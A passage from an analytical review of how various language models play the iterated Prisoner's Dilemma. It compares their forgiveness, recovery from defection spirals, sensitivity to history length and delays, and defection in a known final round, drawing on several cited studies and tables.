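| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| Bayesian program | 99.6% | 3.6% | 48.0% | 3.5% |

Claude has the highest cooperation rate in all three columns for rounds that follow a defection. It was also the least inclined to exploit. After defecting against a cooperating partner, it usually cooperated in the next round, whereas GPT-4o mini defected again two times out of three and Gemini five times out of six.

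Most of the betrayals probably came from the random player, which defected half of the time whatever its partner did. The three models and the Bayesian program almost never broke off mutual cooperation (first column), so few defections can have started among them. Forgiving the random player doesn't affect its next move, and it earns the forgiver one point less than defecting would if the random player defects again, and two points less if it cooperates. A high p_CD in this tournament therefore shows tolerance of erratic partners, which may not extend to partners who exploit deliberately.

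How forgiving the models were depended on their partners. In an earlier tournament with the same prompt and the same 10 per cent chance of ending, but with mostly classic programs as partners, GPT-4o mini cooperated after only 15.5 per cent of betrayals. When the researchers put a random player back into the population in every phase, the figure rose to 23.4 per cent. Gemini's figures in these two tournaments were 3.4 and 11.0 per cent. GPT-4o mini was at least twice as forgiving as Gemini in every comparison, but its own p_CD varied threefold from one set of partners to another.

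Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that Gemini played more kindly against other language models because it inferred that they were not simple programs. But the prompt, as they describe it, did not identify the partner, so Gemini could have inferred this only from the moves. A simpler explanation is that the betrayals were of different kinds. A random player is as likely as not to cooperate after defecting, while a grim trigger never stops defecting once it starts, so a model that sees the history has good reason to treat the two differently.

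Pooling responses across matches also distorts p_CD, because matches in which a model keeps forgiving contribute more responses. Suppose a model plays two ten-round matches against a partner who always defects. It cooperates throughout the first, but in the second it cooperates once and then always defects. The first match contributes nine responses to exploitation, all of them cooperative. The second contributes only one, because every later round follows mutual defection. The model's p_CD is therefore 90 per cent, even though it forgave in only one of the two matches.

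The models' written explanations offer some clues to how they chose between forgiving and retaliating. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models label a random tenth of these explanations. After a partner's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time when the explanation discussed the partner's likely behaviour, and never when it did not. For Gemini the figures were 97 and 85 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that thinking about the partner leads a model to punish. However, only 149 of the OpenAI explanations in the sample followed a defection, and only about 23 of those left the partner out. The choice could also shape the explanation, since a model can hardly justify retaliation without mentioning what the partner did, but can justify cooperation by the payoffs alone.

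### One round at a time

Pal and colleagues asked each model to respond to a single past round, so neither a partner nor a long history could affect the result. They told the model that the final reward was the total number of points, but didn't tell it to maximize them. The model had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, although GPT-5, which ran at its high reasoning setting, could still reason before answering. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

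| Model | First round | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, with some randomness |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

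Four of the five models never cooperated in the round right after a betrayal. They differed in the next round, after they had retaliated and the partner had either gone back to cooperating or defected again. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in both cases, so by this profile it answers each betrayal with exactly one defection. GPT-4o cooperated in neither case. Akata and colleagues had found its predecessor, GPT-4, similarly unforgiving in full games.

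After defecting, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to cooperate in the next round if their partner had also defected than if it had cooperated. GPT-5 cooperated every time after mutual defection, but only about half of the time when it had defected and its partner had cooperated. Gemini cooperated 42 per cent of the time in the first case and 2 per cent in the second. This pattern follows from win-stay lose-shift, which repeats a move that earned 5 (defecting against a cooperator) and drops one that earned 1 (mutual defection).

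Llama was the only model to forgive a betrayal immediately, which it did in about a quarter of the trials. Even so, a partner who defects once against Llama and then cooperates can expect to score slightly less than one who cooperates in both rounds. The defector can expect 5 points in the first round and 0.26 × 3 in the second, or 5.78 in total, compared with 6 for cooperating in both.

A player doesn't benefit from always defecting against Llama either. Pal and colleagues calculate that in a game with a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, only Llama's and GPT-4o's strategies are Nash equilibria against themselves. In an endless game, all five strategies are. Claude's strategy is not an equilibrium in the shorter game because Forgiver is not, and GPT-5's has the same weakness because it also always cooperates after mutual defection.

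### What the previous round adds

When Pal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt instead of one, some of the single-round profiles changed completely. The most useful cases for studying betrayal are those in which a model cooperated while its partner defected, and then retaliated. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated in the round after its retaliation, depending on whether its partner cooperated or defected during the retaliation.

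| Model | Partner cooperated: one round shown | Partner cooperated: two rounds shown | Partner defected again: one round shown | Partner defected again: two rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 25 | 50 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49 | 50 | 28 | 50 |

Showing Claude one earlier round made almost no difference when the partner had returned to cooperation. When the partner had defected again, it switched Claude from always cooperating to never cooperating. The earlier round makes it clear that the partner defected first and hasn't stopped, whereas a single round of mutual defection could be either player's fault. With the earlier round shown, Claude cooperated again only after two rounds of mutual defection.

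This closes the gap that makes Forgiver exploitable. Against the two-round version of Claude, a constant defector repeatedly earns 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.33 instead of the 3 it would get from Forgiver. Llama, by contrast, became easier to exploit. With two rounds in view, it always cooperated after mutual defection and stopped cooperating only when the partner had exploited it twice in a row. A constant defector therefore settles into earning 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.67, which is more than it would earn by cooperating. Consistent with these payoffs, Pal and colleagues' formal analysis found that Claude's two-round strategy is an equilibrium that cooperates fully with its own copy, while Llama's is not an equilibrium.

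Llama's immediate forgiveness was especially unstable. It cooperated after 26 per cent of betrayals when the prompt described only "the previous round", 6 per cent when the prompt said the betrayal came in the first round of the game, and 76 per cent when the betrayal followed a round of mutual cooperation. A twelvefold range, under settings meant to make Llama's answers nearly deterministic, suggests that the wording mattered as much as the partner's record, although a partner with a good record may deserve more patience. GPT-5's forgiveness seemed proportionate. It almost never forgave a betrayal, except when it had exploited the same partner one round earlier, and then it cooperated 46 times out of 50.

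Claude's response to its own defection also depends on how many rounds it sees. When it saw only a round in which it had exploited a cooperating partner, it always cooperated next. When it also saw the round before, it cooperated if its defection had been retaliation, and otherwise kept exploiting its partner in all 50 trials. Claude never defected first in these experiments, so an unprovoked defection would have to come from a mistake, such as a misread move or a faulty instruction. The single-round profile suggests that Claude would cooperate again immediately after such a mistake, but the two-round data suggest that it would keep exploiting its partner.

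### When every defection counts the same

Affonso measured a much larger set of models more coarsely, estimating each model's chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, regardless of what the model itself had done. Both estimates pool all ten cooperation games and all of the model's partners. The frontier models played only against programs.

Affonso sorts the models into four main types. Strict reciprocators usually answer cooperation with cooperation and rarely forgive, and grudge-holders forgive even less. Unconditional defectors rarely cooperate with anyone, while an anti-reciprocator cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation. The paper's supplement adds two intermediate types, moderate and weak reciprocators. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, first after a partner's cooperation and then after its defection.

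| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator (above 60, below 10) | Claude Opus 4.6: 92.8, 4.5; Sonnet 4.6: 91.7, 4.1; Opus 4.5: 90.4, 4.1; Sonnet 4.5: 88.7, 8.8; Haiku 4.5: 68.5, 5.1; Haiku 4.5 Thinking: 67.9, 3.7; GPT-4.1: 72.2, 1.5; GPT-5.4: 64.8, 4.8; GPT-4.1 Mini: 62.9, 5.6; Qwen 3.5 Flash: 70.7, 7.4 |
| Grudge-holder (above 60, below 3) | Gemini 3 Flash: 83.6, 0.3; Gemini 3 Pro: 77.5, 2.8; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 62.8, 0.4 |
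| Moderate reciprocator | GPT-4o Mini: 67.2, 18.3; DeepSeek V3: 54.8, 8.8; DeepSeek R1: 50.7, 22.8; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 54.0, 11.1; Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking: 50.1, 6.6; Ministral 14B: 48.3, 24.1 |
| Weak reciprocator | GPT-4.1 Nano: 35.0, 5.9; GPT-5.3: 34.0, 1.8 |
| Unconditional defector (below 20, below 10) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 12.5, 6.1; GPT-5 Mini: 10.5, 2.8; GPT-5 Nano: 2.1, 1.0 |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama 3.3 70B: 14.3, 22.2 |

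The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is not always clear. GPT-4.1 forgave 1.5 per cent of defections, which makes it a grudge-holder by the stated thresholds, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator. Among the frontier models, the distinction also depends on very few decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, a difference that could easily be chance. The cheaper models give stronger evidence of a difference, as Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated after about 120 of 2,370 defections and Gemini 3 Flash after five or six of 1,875.

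Affonso likens the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but the two numbers aren't enough to tell these strategies apart. Both would have a forgiveness rate of zero. They differ in whether they cooperate after a round in which they defected and their partner cooperated (p_DC), and that response is averaged into the overall rate of cooperation after a partner cooperates.

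Payne and Alloui-Cros found that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation but only 16 per cent after exploiting its partner. Affonso's average of 54 per cent combines the two cases, which hides this difference. So a user can't tell from the grudge-holder label whether a Gemini 3 model would resume cooperating with a partner who had returned to cooperation.

Llama 3.3 is unusual. Affonso warns that a partner who noticed its pattern of play could get more cooperation from it by defecting. But Pal and colleagues found nearly the opposite behaviour in the same model, which cooperated in 99 of 100 answers that followed a partner's cooperation and in every round of the real ten-round games.

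It's doubtful that Llama was responding to its partners at all in Affonso's games. Its cooperation rate had a standard deviation of 9.9 points between trials. A player who ignored the partner and cooperated with a fixed 20 per cent chance in each of ten rounds would show more variation, about 12.6 points. Llama may have cooperated at fairly regular intervals. If it cooperated in every fifth round, a tit-for-tat partner would copy that move one round later, when Llama had already gone back to defecting, so Llama would appear to punish cooperation.

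The labels may have added to the confusion. According to a supplementary note, the letter for cooperation could change from one round to the next. If that happened within a game, a model that relied on the letters in the history would have misread what its partner had done.

### Is Claude the most forgiving model?

Both Payne and Alloui-Cros, who tested Claude 3 Haiku, and Pal and colleagues, who tested Claude Sonnet 4, found that Claude was more willing than most other models to start cooperating again after it had itself defected. Claude 3 Haiku did so more often than its two rivals, both after exploiting a partner and after mutual defection. In the single-round experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated every time in both situations. Straight after a betrayal, however, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. By the strict definition of forgiveness,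 which counts only cooperation straight after a betrayal, Claude Sonnet 4 was therefore as unforgiving as GPT-4o, but it tied with GPT-5 as the most forgiving model if cooperation after mutual defection also counts.

Two differences between the prompts don't explain the gap, though others might. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance of the game ending and instructed them to maximize their score. When Pal and colleagues added a 10 per cent chance of ending to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's answers didn't change. When they told it to maximize its points, it defected in every situation, so that instruction would have widened the gap.

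The request for written reasoning may have mattered more. In one of the published explanations, Claude 3 Haiku forgives the random player in the hope of a longer cooperative relationship. In another, it says that a 10 per cent chance of the game ending is high. Writing out its reasoning can lead a model to forgive a partner for poor reasons, and Claude Sonnet 4 had no room to write any. Nobody has tested this by running the same Claude model with and without the explanation.

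A longer history is a less promising explanation. In the two-round experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 still refused to cooperate right after a betrayal, even when both players had cooperated before it, and the longer history made it harsher towards a partner who kept defecting. In the tournaments, the choice of partners roughly tripled GPT-4o mini's forgiveness, from 15.5 to 47.3 per cent, but a similar multiple would still leave a model that never forgives at zero.

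The remaining factor is the model version, which Affonso's data can roughly test. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear in both that study and the three-company tournament, so differences between their results in the two show the effect of the change of method alone. Pooling the tournament responses after any defection, as Affonso does, would put each model's rate between its p_CD and its p_DD.

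| Model | Range in the three-company tournament | Affonso's rate after any defection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3–47.3% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1–15.1% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, then Haiku 4.5 | 39.7–62.6% | 5.1% |

The change of method may have left Gemini's rate unchanged, and it lowered GPT-4o mini's by a factor of at most 2.6. Claude's rate fell by a factor of at least almost eight. Most of that drop therefore probably reflects a real difference between Claude 3 Haiku and Haiku 4.5, assuming the new games and partners would have affected the older Claude about as much as they affected the other two models.

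The pooled rates also make it unlikely that recent Claude models play Forgiver in long games. In a ten-round match, a Forgiver would cooperate after 44 per cent of a constant defector's moves and about a third of a random player's defections. Affonso's programs included both kinds of partner, yet none of the six Claude models cooperated after more than 9 per cent of defections. They must have kept defecting after most rounds of mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 also became less forgiving in the two-round experiment when its partner kept defecting, but the strategy it showed there would still have cooperated after a third of a constant defector's moves.

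Google's models are the most consistent across the three measurements. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Gemini 3 models all retaliated after more than 85 per cent of betrayals, where a betrayal means that the other side had just exploited them or, in Affonso's broader count, had defected at all. OpenAI's models differ from one another. GPT-4o mini forgave fairly often, GPT-4o never did, and GPT-5's response depended on what had happened in the round before. A buyer therefore can't predict how an agent will respond to a betrayal just from knowing that it runs on an OpenAI model. If the agent runs on Claude, the buyer would also need to know which version.

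## When does one defection become a spiral, and which models recover?

A defection can be an accident, as when an agent misreads a message or a faulty program sends the wrong move. The partner sees only that it earned nothing that round. If the two players are cooperating again a few rounds later, they have recovered. If the first retaliation provokes another, until the players take turns defecting or both defect for good, they are in a defection spiral. The outcome depends on both how forgiving the partner is and how the player who slipped responds to retaliation.

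### One slip between two copies

Suppose two copies of a strategy are cooperating, and one of them, player A, defects by accident. From then on, both follow the strategy exactly. The table lists player A's move first in each round.

| Strategy | Round 1 (the slip) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
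| Forgiver | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

Two grim trigger players never return to cooperation after a defection. In the version Payne and Alloui-Cros used, each player punishes only the opponent's defections, so player A still cooperates in round 2, but both defect from round 3 on.

If player A defects by mistake in round 1, two copies of tit-for-tat take turns defecting indefinitely, because each copies the other's previous move. Two copies of Forgiver do the same. Forgiver always cooperates after mutual defection, but this pair never reaches it. Two copies of win-stay lose-shift both defect in round 2, since player A repeats a defection that scored well, and both then return to cooperation.

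Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift differ only in p_DC. After exploiting a partner, Forgiver makes amends and win-stay lose-shift keeps exploiting, yet only win-stay lose-shift recovers cooperation when paired with a copy of itself. Continued exploitation looks bad in a single player but can help a pair recover. Recovery also depends on the pairing, since a Forgiver does recover with a win-stay lose-shift partner, within three rounds, whichever of them slips.

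A second mistake can end the alternation. Two Forgivers recover from any further mistake after at most one round of mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players recover only if the one who was about to defect cooperates by mistake. If the one who was about to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until another mistake.

Generous tit-for-tat recovers by chance. The two players alternate defections as in ordinary tit-for-tat, but in each round the player who was just exploited cooperates anyway with probability q, which restores mutual cooperation. Recovery takes ten rounds on average at q = 0.1 and would take three at q = 1/3, though a more generous player is also easier to exploit.

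### How long would the tested models take?

The models' own response probabilities mostly lie between zero and one, so we can only calculate an expected recovery time. Let f = p_CD, g = p_DC and d = p_DD. Let E₁ be the expected number of rounds until both players cooperate, counted from a round in which only one defected, and let E₂ be the expected number counted from a round in which both defected.

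After a one-sided defection, the exploited player cooperates with probability f and the exploiter with probability g. Both cooperate with probability fg and both defect with probability (1 − f)(1 − g). Otherwise there is another one-sided defection. The same reasoning applies after mutual defection, where each player cooperates with probability d. This gives two equations:

E₁ = 1 + [f(1 − g) + g(1 − f)] E₁ + (1 − f)(1 − g) E₂

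E₂ = 1 + 2d(1 − d) E₁ + (1 − d)² E₂

For Claude 3 Haiku in the three-company tournament from the previous section, f = 0.626, g = 0.647 and d = 0.397. The equations become E₁ = 1 + 0.463 E₁ + 0.132 E₂ and E₂ = 1 + 0.479 E₁ + 0.364 E₂, so E₁ is 2.8 rounds. The table gives the results for two copies of each model, with two standard strategies for comparison. The last column assumes a 10 per cent chance that the match ends after each round, as in that tournament, but ignores the tournament's 30-round limit.

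| Two copies of | Rounds to recover from a one-sided defection | Rounds to recover from mutual defection | Chance of recovering from a one-sided defection before the match ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.8 | 3.6 | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.9 | 14.2 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6 | 48.2 | 15% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 1 | 81% |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 0.1) | 10 | 14.7 | 47% |

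The matches lasted just under ten rounds on average. Two copies of Claude 3 Haiku would therefore usually recover from a slip before the match ended, while two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually would not. GPT-4o mini falls in between, close to generous tit-for-tat.

These figures assume that each model's profile would also apply when it plays a copy of itself, although the profiles probably reflect mostly betrayals by the random player. Putting profiles from two other tournaments into the same equations tests how much this matters. With the profiles measured mostly against classic programs, GPT-4o mini would take 55 rounds to recover and Gemini 2.5 Flash 145. With those from the tournament that kept bringing back the random player, they would take 22 and 150. GPT-4o mini recovers faster than Gemini in all three cases, but the number of rounds each model needs varies with the tournament used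 to measure its profile.

The calculation also treats mutual cooperation as stable, but it occasionally breaks down. Claude 3 Haiku continued mutual cooperation 98.7 per cent of the time, so one of two copies would break it about once in 39 rounds, compared with once in 63 for Gemini and once in 125 for GPT-4o mini. In a very long game, both copies would cooperate in about 93 per cent of rounds for Claude, 91 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 56 per cent for Gemini. Claude's quick recovery therefore gives it only slightly more cooperation overall than GPT-4o mini, which breaks cooperation less often, unless accidents from outside are common.

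The equations can also be used to estimate recovery for newer models from the single-round answers that Pal and colleagues collected. Two copies of GPT-5 would recover in about 3 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B in 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in between 9 and 10. GPT-4o would never recover, because it answered like grim trigger, and Claude Sonnet 4 would alternate forever, because it answered like Forgiver. GPT-5 never forgave a betrayal in that experiment, but it would still recover quickly because the copy that slipped would defect again about half of the time, and both copies would cooperate after the resulting mutual defection.

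Another assumption is that each model responds only to the last round, which affects the result for Claude Sonnet 4. Under that assumption, two copies would alternate endlessly between cooperating and defecting after a slip. If they instead followed the answers the model gave when it saw two rounds, they would both defect for the next two rounds and then both cooperate.

### When a longer history makes things worse

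Seeing more past rounds can make a model less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play one another for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the models saw, from none to 80. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and told the models to maximize their long-run payoff. The models reasoned in writing before each move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of the seven cooperated less as they saw more rounds. The table gives their cooperation rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

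| Past rounds shown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.1 | 92.1 | 84.9 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 85.3 |

Cooperation broke down in GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, between three and five rounds of history. The other five models (Gemma 3 12B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) cooperated in at least 99.9 per cent of moves whenever they saw any history. The experiment shows that these five models rarely start a spiral, but because copies of them almost never defected against each other, it gives little evidence of whether they could recover from one.

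The decline was more widespread in the other three games: a three-player Public Goods game; the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's claim; and a Trust Game, which pays both players 10 points for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection. As the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the Trust Game fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 50.8 to 6.9 per cent, though both had cooperated perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

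Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The 18 are all the combinations in which cooperation did not stay at 95 per cent or above. They include Mistral 7B in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent, but most of the other declines were much larger.

A long prompt might confuse a model regardless of its content, so the researchers also tested the effect of content separately. In the Trust Game, they kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest few with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, though it recovered less when more of the real rounds were left in. The record of past defections therefore seems to cause most of the decline in cooperation, rather than the length of the prompt.

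One player with a long history may be enough to reduce cooperation in a pair. When two copies of a model played the Trust Game, one given 2 rounds of history and the other 80, the copy with the shorter history always cooperated more. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate was 32.3 per cent with the shorter history and 4.2 per cent with the longer one, and Gemma 3 12B's rates were 38.0 and 17.7 per cent. However, the shorter history always went to player 1, whose payoffs differ from player 2's, so the role may explain part of the gap.

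Written reasoning made some of the declines steeper, but turning it off did not reliably preserve cooperation. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 6.9 per cent of Trust Game moves when it reasoned and in all of them when it gave only its move. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still fell from 96.8 to 25.3 per cent without written reasoning, though more gradually. In the Public Goods game, Gemma 3 12B contributed 74 per cent of the time with 2 rounds of history and 53 per cent with 80 when it reasoned, but never contributed in either case without reasoning.

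Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on samples of reasoning about the Public Goods game, selected for attention to the future. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 85.3 to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and also rose in the other games. They take this as evidence that thinking about the future protects cooperation. But 98 per cent of the selected samples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Two players that always cooperate would recover from any accidental defection, but an opponent could easily exploit either of them.

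### Mistaking a retaliator for a constant defector

A model stuck in mutual defection may also misjudge what kind of partner it has. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examined this in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 each against tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and did not name the opponent's strategy.

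The researchers split the model's reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they asked the model which strategy it was facing and which move it would make, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. Its answer about the opponent's strategy tended to settle before its choice of move. That answer typically settled 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against a constant defector, and 88 per cent of the way through against tit-for-tat.

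As mutual defections accumulated against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook its partner for a constant defector, and its probability of defecting rose above one half. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the model had identified its partner correctly earlier in its reasoning. It also expressed less confusion as the game went on, whether or not it was right about its partner.

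The model must have started each of these spirals itself, because tit-for-tat never defects first. The mistake was not entirely unreasonable, since after ten rounds of mutual defection the visible history looks the same whether the partner is tit-for-tat or a constant defector, a limitation that Das and Dube acknowledge. The model could have found out which it faced by cooperating. With the standard payoffs, it would lose 1 point in the first round, but if the partner is tit-for-tat, cooperating again in the next round would earn 3 points instead of 1.

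A longer history would have helped here if it had included the opening rounds, in which tit-for-tat cooperated. But in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, longer histories kept old defections visible. Recovery seems to depend more on whether the visible rounds contain evidence that the partner will respond to cooperation than on how many rounds are visible.

### Does deleting the history help?

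If a record of defections keeps a spiral going, deleting it might stop the spiral. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this idea in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 20 rounds against a constant defector, and the researchers changed the visible history after 14 rounds. The table gives the four models' combined cooperation rates, in per cent.

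| History shown from then on | First 14 rounds | Last 6 rounds | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25.2 | 19.8 | −5.4 |
| Everything except the partner's defections | 26.9 | 21.9 | −5.1 |
| Last 3 rounds | 24.9 | 20.5 | −4.4 |
| Last 7 rounds | 25.5 | 18.4 | −7.0 |

None of the deletions restored cooperation. Monoli and colleagues conclude that by round 14 the models had formed a habit of retaliating that persisted without the evidence that led to it. The control condition doesn't support this. Cooperation fell about as much when the researchers deleted nothing, presumably because the models were still learning that their partner always defected. The conditions differ by less than 3 points, which could easily be chance with only 288 moves per condition after the change.

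This is also a poor test of recovery because the partner always defected. The pair could not have recovered whatever the model did, and each round gave the model more evidence of defection. In the Trust Game experiment with invented records, the partner was another copy of the model and could respond, so the two results are compatible.

Monoli and colleagues report that the models forgave 8.3 per cent of defections before the deletion and 7.1 per cent after it, but these figures measure p_DD, the chance of cooperating after both players defected. The partner defected in every round, so the study's two categories can only refer to the model's own previous move. The strict measure of forgiveness is p_CD, the chance of cooperating after the model cooperated and its partner defected. The study reports this as the chance of cooperating after cooperation, which was 60 per cent before the deletion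 and 71 per cent after it. The rise probably doesn't mean that deletion made models more forgiving, because the few still cooperating after 14 rounds of defection were the most persistent cooperators.

### Slow messages

Tit-for-tat deters defection partly because it retaliates at once. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested what happens when retaliation comes late. Two copies of GPT-5-mini, or two of Claude Sonnet 4, played a Prisoner's Dilemma that ran continuously for 60 seconds. Each agent could change its move every second, but the change took effect and reached the partner only after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents knew the delay, saw the past 15 seconds of play and aimed only to maximize their own reward. The researchers ran ten games per delay and scored the last 20 seconds of each.

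With both models, the share of time spent in mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, dropped at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, so most of the time lost from cooperation went to one player exploiting the other. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, took this as a sign of patience and defected.

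Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the drop to the temptation to defect before the partner can respond. They suggest that cooperation partly returns at longer delays because each retaliation takes so long that the players exploit and counter-exploit each other fewer times. To check this, they simulated simple players that follow tit-for-tat 80 or 90 per cent of the time and otherwise defect with a probability that grows with the delay, and these players produced the same U-shape.

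The partial recovery may only reflect how short the games were. With a 20-second delay, a 60-second game has room for at most two or three responses, so it may have ended before a spiral could develop. A longer game might show no recovery. The researchers also gave every agent a highly agreeable, careless and anxious personality, which they say made the agents return to cooperation soon after defecting. The experiment shows that delay can start exploitation between such agents, but GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 might behave differently without the personality prompt.

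### Partners who keep cooperating

Another possible way out of a spiral is a partner who always cooperates. A model that has just defected then only has to start cooperating again itself, which takes 1/p_DC rounds on average. In the three-company tournament, that would be 1.5 rounds for Claude 3 Haiku, 3.1 for GPT-4o mini and 6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 2.8, 11.9 and 48.6 for two copies of the same model. Such a partner helps most with the models that recover slowest, but it also goes the most rounds without earning anything when it plays them. It can't bring a grim trigger player back to cooperation at all.

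*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of steadfast cooperators in groups of five copies of one small open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. In each of many episodes, every copy plays every other in ten-round matches. The researchers instruct none, two or all five copies to stay cooperative and resist retaliating. The copies don't know who their partners are, but they see how often copies cooperated and defected in earlier episodes. Cooperation counts as declining if the first defection in a match comes earlier from one episode to the next. The design builds on a 2017 experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which people who kept cooperating helped to hold off such a decline.

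Two steadfast agents in a group of five can't directly influence every pair. Three of the ten pairs contain only ordinary agents, and those pairs can benefit only if the record of earlier cooperation makes the agents more trusting.

In their main findings, which concern individual models, Jung and colleagues report that ordinary chat models often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them, while reasoning models tended to choose short-term gains. Several reasoning models became more reciprocal when the prompt included a reminder to maximize their total payoff over all rounds. Steadfast agents would therefore add little to a group of chat models that already tolerate exploitation. They could shorten spirals of defection among reasoning models, but they would also be the easiest partners to exploit. A reminder about the total payoff may be a simpler way to get the same cooperation.

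## Which models defect when the end is near?

A player who cooperates only to avoid retaliation has no reason to cooperate in a round it knows is the last. A known last round therefore shows which models cooperate because of what may happen later and which cooperate for some other reason.

A test for end-of-game defection works only if the models are told which round is last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models kept cooperating about 90 per cent of the time in games with a hidden length of 7 to 15 rounds. The first version of the paper compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts, but the second version withdrew the comparison because the models had not been told how long the game would last.

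### Ten rounds with an announced end

In the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, each of the five models played one game against every other model and one against a copy of itself. When the prompt gave the length as "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When it gave the length as exactly 10 rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. The other four models never defected, so GPT-5 scored 32 points against each of them and they each scored 27.

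GPT-5 did not apply backward induction, which would have led it to defect from the first round. But against a partner who returns cooperation, the best plan is to defect only in the last round. Cooperating throughout would earn only 30 points, as would defecting from round nine on.

Pal and colleagues also gave the models a single-round version of the game and told them there would be no further interaction. The payoffs were the same as in round ten of the longer game.

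| Model | Cooperated in a single-round game | Cooperated in round ten of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 trials | In every game |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 50 | In every game |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | In every game |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | Never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | In every game |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o clearly can defect when there are no later rounds. In round ten, they were either reciprocating nine rounds of cooperation or failing to connect the round number with the game's length. The prompt gave the length near the top and the round number at the end, after the list of past moves. GPT-5's high reasoning setting may have helped it make the connection, but reasoning may not be enough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and cooperated.

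All of the games had the same first nine rounds, so each model faced essentially the same choice in round ten every time. The games therefore provide less evidence than the same number of games with different histories would.

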